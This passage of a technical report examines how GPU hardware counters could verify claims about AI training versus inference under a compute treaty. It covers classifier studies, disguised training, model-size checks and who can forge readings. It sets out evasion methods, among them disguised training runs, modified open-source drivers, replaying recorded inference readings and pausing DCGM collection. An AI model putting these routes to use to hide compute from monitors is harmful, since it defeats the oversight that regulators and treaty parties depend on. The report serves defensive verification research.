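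### How much tolerance honest jobs need

The 2-percentage-point tolerance that worked in the laboratory is far too strict for production jobs. Even a 10-point tolerance would have rejected about a fifth of them, although all were reported honestly. On 10,000 H100s, a 10-point discrepancy over a month amounts to 2.6 × 10²⁴ BF16 operations, more than twice the size of a prohibited run.

Excluding the 82 jobs with known errors, 16.7% of the remaining 526 jobs, or about 88, still had gaps of more than 10 points. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large gaps consistently came from errors in the formulas and not from the counters. That holds for the cases they describe, but it's too strong as a general statement because so many gaps remain unexplained.

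If all the errors in the 288-GPU group were overstatements, OFU must have averaged about 2 points higher than the claims in the other 543 jobs for the overall averages to match. Padding, recomputation and hidden training would each raise OFU above the claims.

Some of the gap may only reflect what each figure includes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21% for steady pretraining but 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included, so the choice of time window alone changes the figure by 3 points. Its MFU calculation also leaves out the core operations of attention, which made up about 2% of the total in pretraining. This share would normally grow with longer texts, and the counters would include these operations.

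These production errors come from predicting the counters with a formula for the whole model, which is a cruder test than summing over the kernels in a trace. A verifier with a complete kernel trace should be able to get smaller errors, because the sum includes recomputation and attention. Pedersen and colleagues didn't try this, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Honest users and summary figures

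The study shows that counters can expose large errors in software claims, including errors that the people running the jobs hadn't noticed. It didn't test whether counters can catch deliberate forgery, since nobody in the study was trying to deceive anyone. A claim of 54% for a job running at 26% is easy to spot, but a dishonest operator who can read the same counters would choose a claim that fits them.

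All 608 jobs were also training jobs, but a verifier most needs to test claims that a job was inference. The claim for each job was a single utilization figure, from which a verifier can't determine the order or purpose of the kernels that ran.

In one other case, engineers used counters and a trace together. A robotics model was training on 256 H100s with a surprisingly low OFU, so the team recorded a PyTorch trace to find out why. The trace contained thousands of communication events, during which the tensor cores were idle. The events came from a debugging option someone had left on, and turning it off raised OFU by a factor of 2.5. The team had no reason to doubt the trace and didn't use the counters to test it.

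The study also lacks independence, because Pedersen and colleagues work for NVIDIA, which makes the chips, the counters, DCGM and Megatron-LM, and they were proposing OFU as a new measure. They published unfavorable results, such as the correlation of 0.53 and the results for the 16-GPU jobs, but another operator should repeat the study.

### Comparisons by others

No other cluster operator seems to have published a comparison of claimed computation with tensor counters. CoreWeave tells customers how to calculate MFU and treats tensor activity as the upper limit on MFU, since a model can't do useful matrix multiplication while the tensor cores are idle. Checking a claim against this limit is a quick way to catch an inflated one, like the mixture-of-experts job's, but it can't catch an understated one. Kempner Institute's *Performance Monitoring* tells users of a Harvard cluster to calculate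 MFU themselves and to read the counters separately. Neither guide gives results for a set of jobs.

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) compares nvidia-smi's utilization figure with DCGM's SM activity in a study of 7,399 jobs on 319 A100s at a university. Both figures come from the GPU, so the study doesn't test a claim about computation.

Users had to state in advance how long each job would run, and only about 20% of estimates were within a factor of two of the actual time. Some users had good reason to ask for extra time, but a verifier should still expect many honest declarations to be badly wrong. Sheinberg and colleagues also collected DCGM readings every 100 milliseconds for several months, using less than 1% of one processor core per machine, so frequent readings are practical on a working cluster.

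Outside data centres, the nearest comparison uses published figures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 pairs of training compute estimates. One estimate in each pair came from the model's architecture and training data, and the other from the number of GPUs, their peak rate, their utilization and the training time. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both and treat a large difference as a possible sign of undercounting.

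The two estimates may not be fully independent. If a developer reports utilization as MFU, that figure already includes an operation count based on the model's architecture, so the same mistake can affect both estimates. Using OFU instead would avoid this. Erben and colleagues also recommend letting developers submit averages instead of logs for every GPU, because individual logs become unwieldy on clusters of 100,000 GPUs. However, the results from the 608 jobs suggest that averaging too broadly is risky.

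The data for a better test probably already exists. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a tracing system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs that continuously records when each kernel started, how long it ran and which stream it ran on. An operator with such a system could add the matrix sizes, predict the counter readings from the trace, and compare the predictions with DCGM's readings. The operator could then insert false entries into some traces and ask a separate team to find them.

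## Telling training from inference by counters alone

The checks described so far use the trace to predict the counter readings. A verifier can also infer from the readings what kind of job probably ran and compare that with the label on the trace. This check doesn't depend on matrix sizes or kernel names from the operator, so the operator has fewer things to lie about.

A verifier might want to learn from counters alone which class of work ran (training, inference or something unrelated to AI), whether a named program ran, or whether a particular trace is true. Identifying the class of work does not show that the trace is true. Even if the readings correctly point to inference, the trace could still name the wrong model or misstate how much work the GPU did.

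### 1,404 labelled runs

In a June 2026 paper, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the nine NVML signals described earlier are enough to tell if a GPU is training a model. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200 data-centre chip.

| Work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 |
| Training disguised as other work | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Non-AI work and idle GPUs | 185 |

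The ordinary training jobs included small image classifiers, GPT-2, and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters split over several GPUs. Three-quarters of the inference runs used language models, the largest of which had 671 billion parameters. The non-AI jobs included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, or an average of five minutes of GPU time each. A month of real training includes restarts, pauses to save progress and changes of settings, most of which would not occur in a five-minute run.

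Rahman and Tajdari checked NVML's power readings on a desktop computer against those from a smart plug. Across 13 undisguised workloads, power at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for each additional watt that NVML reported. The match was looser for disguised training because some disguises made the CPU work hard, and NVML doesn't measure CPU power.

### From readings to features

The researchers cut each recording into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 numbers ("features") for each window. Of these, 117 are simple statistics such as the mean, maximum and standard deviation, with 13 for each of the nine signals.

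Another 15 features measure *autocorrelation*, or how closely a signal resembles a delayed copy of itself. If *x*ₜ is the reading at second *t* and *m* is the window's mean, the autocorrelation at a delay of *d* seconds is

r(*d*) = sum of (*x*ₜ − *m*)(*x*ₜ₊*d* − *m*) ÷ sum of (*x*ₜ − *m*)²

If a job repeats a pattern every ten seconds, a reading above the mean will usually be followed by another ten seconds later, so r(10), the correlation between readings ten seconds apart, will be high. The features include this correlation for utilization, power and memory at delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. Other features include the main repeating cycle in the power readings, the rate at which memory use grows, and the share of time the GPU was idle.

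The classifier is a *random forest* of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether mean power is above a certain level, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the window came from training. The forest did slightly better than the alternatives. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached only 89.8% accuracy, so combinations of features seem to matter.

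Rahman and Tajdari describe a two-stage version for practical use, in which one forest identifies AI work and a second identifies which of that work is training. The second forest doesn't use absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, so training is harder to disguise by copying the levels of an inference job. They don't report a separate accuracy for this version.

### What 98.2% accuracy means

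The classifier correctly determined whether a 30-second window came from training 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of training windows and mistook 3.1% of the others for training. Rahman and Tajdari present these results as excluding disguised training, but the windows came from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must have included some.

They measured this accuracy with five-fold cross-validation, keeping all windows from the same run in the same fold. Most workloads had several runs, however, so the classifier had often trained on another run of the program it was tested on. A harder test left out one undisguised workload at a time, and accuracy was still 97.6%. That is reassuring, although a language model left out of the training data probably behaved much like the ones left in.

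The classifier also worked on GPU models that were absent from its training data. It was tested on each of nine models after training on the other eight, and its accuracy was 100% on all but the B200. For the B200, accuracy was 99.4% according to the paper's text and 99.8% according to its table. These figures are higher than the overall 98.2%, perhaps because the training data included the same programs running on the other eight models. Accuracy on unfamiliar models was lower when the training data came from only one GPU model. A classifier trained only on a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, so a verifier should collect training examples on the kind of hardware it will monitor.

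Window length made surprisingly little difference. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows, which are too short to calculate autocorrelation at delays of 5, 10 or 20 seconds. Most of the classifier's accuracy on this set of jobs therefore can't have depended on those longer patterns. The classifier probably relied more on signal levels and second-to-second changes. This is a concern because heavy prefill and training can have very similar levels.

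A false-alarm rate of 3.1% is also high for a large data centre. If 10,000 GPUs do only inference for a month, they produce 876 million separate 30-second windows, and about 27 million of these would set off an alarm. How far the verifier can trust an alarm depends on how common training is:

| Share of windows that are training | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

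The lower row corresponds to the 42-minute run of 10²² operations from the first section. This run is much easier to find by looking at the whole cluster, because if all 10,000 GPUs train at once, the share of GPUs with an alarm should jump from about 3% to about 99% for 42 minutes. The verifier can also raise the classifier's probability threshold for an alarm, which reduces false alarms but misses more training.

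### Disguised training

The researchers then ran five rounds in which they designed new ways to disguise training, tested them on the existing classifier, and retrained the classifier on the results. This produced 20 families of disguise. In the last round, they designed the disguises with knowledge of how the previous classifier worked.

When the classifier was trained on examples of a disguise, it detected all later examples of that disguise. Disguises absent from the training data should matter more to a verifier. To measure how well the classifier detects these, Rahman and Tajdari left each family of disguises out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on it.

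| Type of disguise | Families | Average detection | Range between families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one GPU | 14 | 93.8% | 59–100% |
| Training on several GPUs | 4 | 99.9% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | 2 | 65% | 43–87% |

The 43% was for LoRA fine-tuning, but the result from before retraining may be more worrying, because some disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier got past it 94% of the time. The 43–87% range applies only after the verifier has collected examples of similar disguises and retrained the classifier on them, so a new kind of disguise could work for some time.

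Rahman and Tajdari call this round a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. But an operator may get the classifier without stealing it, because each side in an agreement between states will probably want to know how the other judges its data centres. Rahman and Tajdari have also released their own classifier to invite attacks on it. The verifier could publish the method and keep the training examples secret, but nobody has tested how much protection that gives.

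Even a detection rate of 43% might be enough to catch a long training run. If the rate applies to each 30-second window, a GPU that trains for an hour sets off about 51 alarms, compared with about 4 for one that isn't training. But the errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. A program that only resembles training could set off an alarm in nearly every window, and well-disguised training could set off almost none. The averages don't show how often either happens.

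The multi-GPU results are the most relevant to a treaty and are very good, but they come from machines with at most eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many machines to remain distinctive because the GPUs have to exchange so much data. This is plausible, but the network between machines behaves differently from NVLink, and the nine signals don't include network traffic.

The researchers also tested only disguises that worked through PyTorch. They didn't test an evader who writes custom GPU kernels, which a state that wants to hide a large run could afford to do.

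### The cost of a disguise

Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguising training adds overhead that is "unviable at frontier scale". This follows from their backward-pass argument, since an evader would have to slow training down or run other work alongside it. They don't measure the overhead for a large run, and they leave the performance penalty of a disguise designed to evade the classifier to future work.

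How much an evader will sacrifice to avoid detection depends on the evader's aim. Rahman and Tajdari compare their work with *Detecting covert cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal and colleagues, 2019), which used hardware counters to find people secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Gangwal and colleagues predicted that miners could avoid detection by mining less but would lose money. That should deter a miner, whose only goal is profit, but a government that wants a prohibited model for strategic reasons might accept training that takes twice as long.

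### Warnings from malware detection

Research on detecting malicious software with processor counters is a reason to be cautious about high accuracy figures. Zhou and colleagues argued in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?* (2018) that low-level counts don't reliably separate malicious programs from harmless ones. In one test, their detector missed ransomware they had put inside an ordinary text editor.

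Part of this objection doesn't apply to AI training. Whether a program is malicious depends on its purpose. Encrypting a user's files may be part of a backup or an attack, and the processor does similar work in both cases. Training and inference involve different computations, so a classifier has a physical difference to detect, although it may still learn an accidental difference between the example programs.

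If most of the training runs in a dataset used large models and most of the inference runs used small ones, a classifier could score well just by measuring memory use. Rahman and Tajdari partly addressed this in the last round by adding inference runs on data-centre GPUs with models matched in size.

*SoK: The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security* (Das et al., 2019) warns that counts can vary between runs of the same program, and that a security tool can fail if its designers ignore this. GPUs have comparable pitfalls, including the clock-speed and multiplexing errors described earlier. Anyone repeating the training study would need to know the sampling rate, driver version and clock settings, since a classifier could learn any of these along with the workload.

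### Adding DCGM's counters

Rahman and Tajdari used nine NVML signals, not DCGM's counters, although their paper is a little confusing about this. They say the classifier recognizes the NVLink traffic of training, and they list tensor-core utilization among the useful signals, but none of the nine signals measures either. At most, the classifier could have picked up side effects, such as a drop in power while GPUs wait for data from one another.

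They expect DCGM's counters to improve detection, since a monitor with more information should do at least as well as one with less. The size of the improvement depends on which honest jobs cause false alarms. Tensor activity should help a lot if many of those jobs are decode, but not if they are mostly prefill.

NVLink traffic might distinguish some of the prefill cases from training. But it also varies with how the operator divides the model among GPUs, so a classifier would need examples of many arrangements. Otherwise, it might learn that heavy traffic always means training.

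Existing methods are enough to test this. The code for the study's workloads is public, so someone could rerun the jobs on data-centre GPUs, collect the NVML signals and DCGM's counters at the same time, and train one classifier on each set and a third on both. The comparison should use workloads and disguises that none of the classifiers has seen, because accuracy on familiar ones is already close to 100%.

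### Estimating a model's size

More detailed counters can reveal something about the model itself. WAVE (Xu et al., 2026) collects its counters with Nsight Compute. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it uses 24 counters per kernel to identify families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy. WAVE's code and data, in sept-usc's *Wave* on GitHub, are for checking a claim about the model's minimum or maximum size, which is a somewhat different task. It isn't clear how the 87–93% relates to those checks.

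Counters can reveal size because larger weight matrices take more operations and more bytes to process. One of the tests in the repository compares the bytes a GPU loads for part of the attention calculation with the theoretical number. In a simple transformer, each layer begins attention with three square weight matrices. If each token consists of 4,096 numbers, these matrices take up

3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes = 101 MB

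in a 16-bit format. If each token has only 2,048 numbers, they take up 25 MB. A reading near 101 MB therefore suggests a width of 4,096, although a different design or number format could give the same total. Counting how often the pattern repeats gives the number of layers.

The software then searches for a model that would fit the readings but violate the claimed limit. Suppose an operator runs a model with 8 billion parameters. If the operator truthfully claims at least 6 billion, the search should find no model below 6 billion that fits the readings. If the operator falsely claims at least 10 billion, the search should find a model below 10 billion that fits. sept-usc provides tests with claims 25% below and 25% above the true size, using GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on two consumer GPUs and an H100.

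A minimum size is useful to a customer who pays for a large model and wants to know that the cloud company isn't substituting a small one. A verifier of an AI agreement would more often want a maximum. The repository tests this case, in which an operator tries to make a large model look smaller, but the data come from one small configuration with 13 disguised runs and one undisguised run. That is too little data to predict how well the check would work on a modern model.

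The earlier arithmetic lacked the model's size. If WAVE confirms the size and the verifier has a trustworthy token count, the only unknown left is the number of operations per parameter per token, which distinguishes training from inference.

WAVE is too slow for continuous monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari give an overhead of 1,200–5,300%, which means a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. A verifier could still use WAVE for spot checks. Profiling one inference step in 1,000 would add about 1–5% to the total running time, ignoring the time needed to start and stop the profiler. But an operator would notice the slowdown during a profiled step and could run the declared model whenever the profiler was on. A spot check can therefore confirm the size of the model that ran during the profiled step, but not what ran during the other 999.

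### Matching a known program

A verifier who already knows what should have run can compare the counter readings with those recorded from an earlier run of that program. Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *ShadowScope* to protect GPU programs from hackers. They run a program in a secure setting and record its counter readings as a "golden model". Later runs should produce similar readings, and a large difference suggests that someone has interfered with the program.

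Comparing a GPU program's run with an earlier recording is difficult because thousands of threads run at once, other jobs compete for the same hardware, and a different input can change how the program uses memory. A recording of the whole program would rarely match a later run, so ShadowScope divides the recording into segments, usually one per kernel, and checks each separately.

To find where a segment begins and ends, the researchers insert a small marker function before and after each kernel. The function uses an unusual memory operation, which one of the counters records, so the markers stand out in the readings. They can also carry information such as the kernel's input size and grid dimensions, which tells the checking software which recording to use. Kernel by kernel, the process works like this:

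1. The marker shows that a kernel is about to start and identifies its settings.
2. The software collects counts such as instructions executed and data read or written.
3. It compares them statistically with the recording for the same kernel and settings.
4. If any segment differs too much, it rejects the run.

Almusaddar and colleagues tested the software on a V100 and a consumer RTX 4060 against four kinds of attack, including memory errors that let an attacker redirect a kernel. Under controlled conditions, its best detection rate was 100% and its lowest false-alarm rate was zero. The researchers also propose building the checks into the GPU, which would require changing the chip and would slow programs by an average of 4.6%.

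ShadowScope assumes a much weaker opponent than a treaty verifier faces. Its attacker is a remote user without special privileges, who can't alter the counters or how the software reads them. The program's owner cooperates by adding markers and making the reference recordings. In a dispute over a forged trace, the owner may be the one lying, and could put the expected markers around the wrong kernels.

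Someone independent would therefore have to make the recordings. Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors temporary access to an operator's code, which could make this possible. The inspectors would run the declared inference program with a range of batch sizes and prompt lengths, and store the readings for each. They would have to repeat this after major software updates, because a new library version can use different kernels for the same calculation.

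ShadowScope's software also can't measure other programs' work, because it reads counters through CUPTI, which covers only kernels in the profiler's own *context* (roughly, the same running program). If the declared program runs correctly while another program trains a model on the same GPU, the segments might all match. To account for any extra work, the verifier would also need DCGM's readings, which cover the whole device.

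### From a label to a trace

A classifier that only reports whether a GPU is training, once every 30 seconds, leaves almost all of a trace untested. At 5,000 kernels per second, each result covers 150,000 kernels. A trace could list the wrong kernels, the wrong model or half the real number of tokens and still pass, as long as it correctly stated whether the GPU was training. Matching the counters to a known program tests far more of the trace, but only for kernels that the verifier has recorded in advance.

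None of the three studies tested its system on a forged trace. The training classifier received no trace, WAVE's tests concern model size, and ShadowScope looks for programs that hackers have changed. A verifier therefore can't use their accuracy figures to estimate what share of forged traces the systems would catch.

A classifier could still make forgery harder if a verifier uses it with the arithmetic from earlier sections. The arithmetic compares totals, while the classifier can also use how readings change over time. A forger who passes off training as prefill can choose token counts that fit the tensor and memory readings, but cannot change the classifier's output once the training has run. If the classifier labels the workload as training with high confidence for hours, the verifier has reason to doubt the prefill claim even though all its totals match.

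It is uncertain whether this works for prefill. Rahman and Tajdari concluded from the overlap in arithmetic intensity that a detector needs to follow changes over time, but they don't report how well the classifier did on the overlapping configurations. Their study also didn't include busy prefill servers, whose power and utilization could be as high and steady as a training run's. Recording a few hundred hours from such servers, running models of the same size as those in the training runs, would show how many false alarms they cause.

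## Who can alter a counter reading

The arithmetic and the classifiers both rely on accurate counter readings. A verifier gets these readings from a database, not directly from the counting circuit, after several programs have handled them. Anyone who controls one of those programs may be able to change the readings.

### From the circuit to the database

In one second of the 8-billion-parameter training run described earlier, an H100 running at 1,830 MHz goes through 1.83 billion cycles, and its tensor cores are busy for about 732 million of them. The verifier eventually receives this as a tensor activity of 0.40. An operator who claims the run is decode for 32 users needs the verifier to receive 0.09 instead.

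Software chooses which events the counters record, but the hardware does the counting. The values then pass to the *kernel driver*, the part of the host's operating system that communicates with the GPU. (This kernel is the core of the operating system, not one of the GPU kernels in a trace.) NVML or DCGM requests the values from the driver and converts them into the figures users see.

When DCGM multiplexes conflicting fields, it reports an estimate that it calculates on the host, where the administrator controls the software.

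An exporter then publishes DCGM's figures for a database to collect. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* shows one such exporter's list of fields, a text file with one line per field, so removing a field takes a small edit. The driver's version number is on the same list, so a verifier who wants to know which driver produced the readings has to rely on the same path that carries the readings.

| Step | Who controls it | What checks the code | What a change requires |
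|---|---|---|---|
| Counting circuit | NVIDIA, through the chip's design | Nothing, since it isn't code | Altering the chip |
| Firmware on the GPU | NVIDIA | The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature when it starts | NVIDIA's signing key or a flaw in the check |
| Kernel driver | The administrator of the operating system | The host can check a signature, but the GPU doesn't | Administrator rights |
| NVML or DCGM | The administrator of the operating system | Nothing on the GPU | Administrator rights |
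| Exporter | Whoever installs it | Nothing on the GPU | Access to its settings or output |
| Transfer to the verifier | Usually the operator, until the data arrive | Nothing on the GPU | Access to the connection or to the operator's copy |

Ordinary users can't read the counters by default. Since version 418.43 of the Linux driver, profiling has required administrator rights, and the DCGM service must also run with those rights. This keeps users from spying on one another, but it doesn't restrict the administrator.

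### Firmware signing and secure boot

The GPU's firmware has the strongest protection of any code on this path. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused into each chip, which the GPU uses to prove its identity. When the GPU starts, a mechanism called Secure Boot allows only firmware signed by NVIDIA to run. The hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset. Even an operator with full control of the host can't simply install firmware that undercounts busy cycles.

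The signature shows who released the firmware, but not that it is free of flaws. An old version with a known weakness may still have a valid signature, so the verifier also needs to know which version is running. Nertney and Mandakolathur list attempts to roll back to older software among the threats that NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode covers. However, most GPUs whose counters a verifier reads won't be in that mode, for reasons explained below.

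It isn't clear how much of a reading's path runs through signed firmware. GPUs from the Turing generation onwards have a small processor called the GPU System Processor (GSP). According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the GSP takes over setup and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the host's CPU. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA's description of a driver split between the CPU and the GSP.

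Neither source explains which part reads the performance counters, and I would not assume that it is the GSP.

Counter values reach the host without a signature, whether the GSP or the CPU driver collects them. If signed firmware on the GSP collects them, they are protected until they leave the chip, and that firmware would be a natural place to add a signature. If the driver reads the counters directly, no signed code handles the values.

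All of this protection depends on trusting NVIDIA. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that most companies in the AI chip supply chain are in countries allied with the United States. A US verifier inspecting a foreign data centre may be satisfied with NVIDIA's signature, but a Chinese verifier inspecting an American one might suspect that the US government could compel NVIDIA to sign something else.

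### The kernel driver

The driver has much weaker protection. NVIDIA offers a proprietary and an open-source version of its Linux kernel driver, and publishes instructions for building the open one. Blackwell GPUs and later generations work only with the open version. *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) gives the same requirement for Grace Hopper systems. An operator can therefore build a modified driver and run it on the most recent hardware.

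An administrator could also tamper with a proprietary driver, or leave the driver alone and change the numbers later, so publishing the source code didn't create this weakness. Open code even helps an honest operator, because a verifier can inspect it, build an approved version, and compare that with the version on the machine. However, it is difficult to establish reliably which version is on the machine.

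The host has a Secure Boot separate from the GPU's. It uses certificates stored on the motherboard to check the signatures of the operating system and its drivers. This can keep out an intruder, but the owner can normally decide which certificates the machine accepts, so the check offers little assurance if the owner is the suspect.

### What an attestation report covers

A GPU can use *attestation* to prove which firmware it is running. The verifier's software sends the GPU a random number and asks for a signed report. The software then checks the signature against the GPU's certificate and compares the report's "measurements" with reference values from NVIDIA. These measurements are fingerprints of firmware and settings, not readings of how busy the chip was.

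NVIDIA describes attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware. The checks in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* cover things like certificates, the signatures on the reference values and the GPU's architecture. There seems to be no field for a counter value, so a valid report doesn't confirm a counter reading, such as a tensor activity of 0.09.

Attestation doesn't verify the kernel driver either, although one set of reference values has "driver" in its name. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user who had loaded a modified kernel driver was surprised that attestation still succeeded. A reply explained that the measurements cover the GPU's built-in firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver on the host.

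This evidence comes from one user's experience and a reply from someone whose affiliation isn't shown, so a verifier should repeat the test. But the explanation makes sense, because the GPU can fingerprint only what it holds. The user concluded that the host's CPU would have to attest to the driver separately.

A GPU can fail attestation even if no one has tampered with it. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the chip's measurements. NVIDIA warns that these GPUs can fail attestation under some driver versions, but says such failures aren't a security problem.

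The verifier may also struggle to find out what a changed measurement means. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists what each measurement covers for its ConnectX-8 network adapters, but no equivalent list for its GPUs seems to be public.

### Confidential computing turns the counters off

*Confidential computing* comes closest to protecting the whole software stack. A customer's work runs inside an encrypted virtual machine that the host's operator can't read or alter. The CPU attests to the virtual machine, the GPU attests to its firmware, and encryption protects data passing between them. If a verifier could approve the software in that virtual machine, including the driver and DCGM, the operator would have far fewer chances to change a reading.

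NVIDIA turns off the performance counters in this mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that someone could use them to infer what a GPU is doing, which a customer who pays for confidentiality wants to prevent. A verifier wants to make that same inference. DCGM's profiling fields rely on hardware counters, so they presumably stop working too. It is unconfirmed whether coarser NVML readings, such as power draw, remain available.

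NVIDIA has a developer mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. Its documents are inconsistent about how well this works. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that developers can use the counters in this mode, but *Known Issues* rules out profiling with Nsight Compute in any confidential-computing mode.

The disagreement matters little to a verifier because, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), GPUs in developer mode fail attestation. With these products, the verifier cannot have an attested confidential GPU and readable counters at the same time.

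### Who can forge which record

The table compares what a tenant and an operator could do to four records. It separates an operator who controls only the host's software from one who can also change the GPU's firmware or hardware. A framework log is what the training or inference software records about itself, such as its MFU or the number of tokens it served. Signed readings are still only a proposal.

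| Record | Tenant | Operator who controls the host | Operator who can change firmware or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework log | Can forge it | Can forge it | Can forge it |
| Profiler trace | Can forge it | Can forge it | Can forge it |
| DCGM reading | Can't forge it if the provider runs the driver and DCGM | Can forge it once the count leaves the chip | Can also falsify the count |
| Signed reading | Can't forge it | Can't forge it, but can withhold it | Can forge it with a stolen key or an altered circuit |

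### Tenants

Counters are most useful against a dishonest tenant. The tenant's software writes the log and the trace, so the tenant can forge either by editing a file. If the cloud provider reads the counters, the tenant would have to break into the provider's systems or get help from someone who works there to forge a reading. Without that access, the tenant can still disguise the work itself but can't falsify the readings it produces.

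This assumes that the provider runs the operating system, which depends on how the tenant rents the GPU. On a managed cluster, the provider's staff usually administer the machines. But many providers offer virtual machines and assign physical GPUs to them, an arrangement called *pass-through*. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that only the driver inside the virtual machine can then access the GPU. If the tenant administers that virtual machine, the tenant controls the driver and any copy of DCGM that runs on top of it.

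The provider may also be able to read the counters through the baseboard management controller, a small management computer in most servers that has its own network connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur include performance counters among the information about attached devices that technicians can get through it. They don't specify which counters, so a provider would have to check whether tensor activity is among them.

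A tenant who turns on confidential computing also blocks most of this route, because the GPU then reports only basic health information to the management computer. A provider that has to monitor its customers could refuse to offer that mode, but some customers legitimately need it, for example to protect medical data.

The mode is also poorly suited to very large training runs, at least in the August 2025 release. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network adapters exchange data directly with GPU memory. Without GPUDirect RDMA, training across many machines would probably be much slower. A tenant could still train within a single machine, but eight H100s at 40% of their BF16 peak would need about 37 days to perform 10²² operations.

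Finally, the cloud provider has to be honest. It might own the AI developer that rents its GPUs, or depend on that developer for most of its revenue. If the two cooperate, the provider's readings are no more trustworthy than an operator's.

### Operators

An operator who controls the host can change a reading at any step after it leaves the chip. Rahman and Tajdari write that without a protected read path, "an adversary with software privilege simply returns forged values". Firmware signing doesn't prevent this. Even if the GPU in the example correctly counts 732 million busy cycles, the operator can still report a tensor activity of 0.09.

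An operator who controls the driver can alter counter readings even if the verifier installs its own copy of DCGM, because DCGM gets its values from the driver. If the verifier supplies the driver too, the operator can still alter the readings through the operating system. Each layer of software depends on the one below it, so the verifier needs a chain of checked software that starts in hardware the operator can't alter.

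Against such an operator, then, unsigned counter readings are only slightly better evidence than a kernel trace. Editing a database is about as easy as editing a trace. The counters do still have some advantages:

- An operator can leave training kernels out of a trace by not recording them. Since the counters cover all the work on the GPU, the operator has to replace readings actively.
- The false readings have to keep coming from every machine for as long as the training lasts. This probably involves more staff, any of whom might report it.
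- A modified driver is physical evidence in a sense that a missing line in a log isn't. If inspectors find one that changes tensor activity, the operator will have trouble calling it a mistake.

These advantages would make forgery riskier for a company that fears inspections and whistleblowers, but they would matter less to a government that runs the data centre itself and chooses who works there.

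An operator who can alter the hardware is even more dangerous. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode protects against basic physical attacks, such as using a device to read traffic between the CPU and the GPU, but Nertney and Mandakolathur place "sophisticated physical attacks" outside its scope. A state that has spent billions of dollars on a data centre could afford to try such attacks. O'Gara and colleagues therefore call for protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states.

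Attacks of this kind are harder to carry out on thousands of GPUs than on one. But if opening one chip reveals a flaw the operator can exploit on every GPU of the same model, they may not need to open the rest.

### Replayed readings

Forged counter readings still have to be consistent with one another. An operator who lowers the tensor activity reading to match a decode claim must also raise the DRAM activity reading and adjust the readings for power draw and clock speed. The bytes recorded as sent over NVLink by one GPU must match those recorded as received by the others. An operator who makes up the numbers will probably get some of these relationships wrong.

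Instead of making up readings, the operator can run real inference, save the counter readings, and submit them again while the GPUs are training. Such a *replay* satisfies every relationship between the counters because the readings came from a real workload. If the operator saves readings from a whole machine, the NVLink figures for its GPUs will also match each other.

Replay also defeats the comparison with the trace. The operator can save the kernel trace of the same inference run and submit it with the readings. The two records will agree as well as any genuine pair because they come from the same real run, made at a different time or on a different machine. A classifier would correctly label that run as inference, whatever the operator was running during the check.

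Suppose an operator with 10,000 H100s runs inference on 1,000 of them and submits copies of their records for the other 9,000. If those 9,000 train at 40% of their BF16 peak, they can perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations in a month, nine times the amount the draft treaty would prohibit.

A verifier would notice crude copies, because an hour of tensor activity at one reading per second is a series of 3,600 numbers, and two GPUs are very unlikely to produce the same series by chance. An operator who expects this test could use a larger set of recordings or alter the copies slightly. The operator could also use the arithmetic that predicts readings from a trace to help generate plausible new ones. Nobody seems to have tested how well a verifier can recognize such forgeries, but honest readings vary enough that it would be unwise to rely on a verifier catching them.

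Testing the counters with a known load doesn't rule out false readings at other times either, because the operator can pass on the true readings during the test and return to false ones afterwards. The test shows only that the counters and the read path can work correctly.

Consistency between the records is much stronger evidence when the operator doesn't control one of them. If requests enter through a gateway that the verifier runs, readings replayed from yesterday won't match today's requests. The verifier can also require each reading to include a fresh random number, as attestation reports already do. Rahman and Tajdari recommend this to prevent replay, but it works only if something outside the operator's control signs the number and the reading together.

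### Paused counters

An operator or technician can also stop the readings with DCGM's pause function, which frees the counters for developer tools. According to NVIDIA, a pause affects every GPU that the DCGM service monitors, no matter which user requested it, and the profiling fields stay blank until someone resumes collection.

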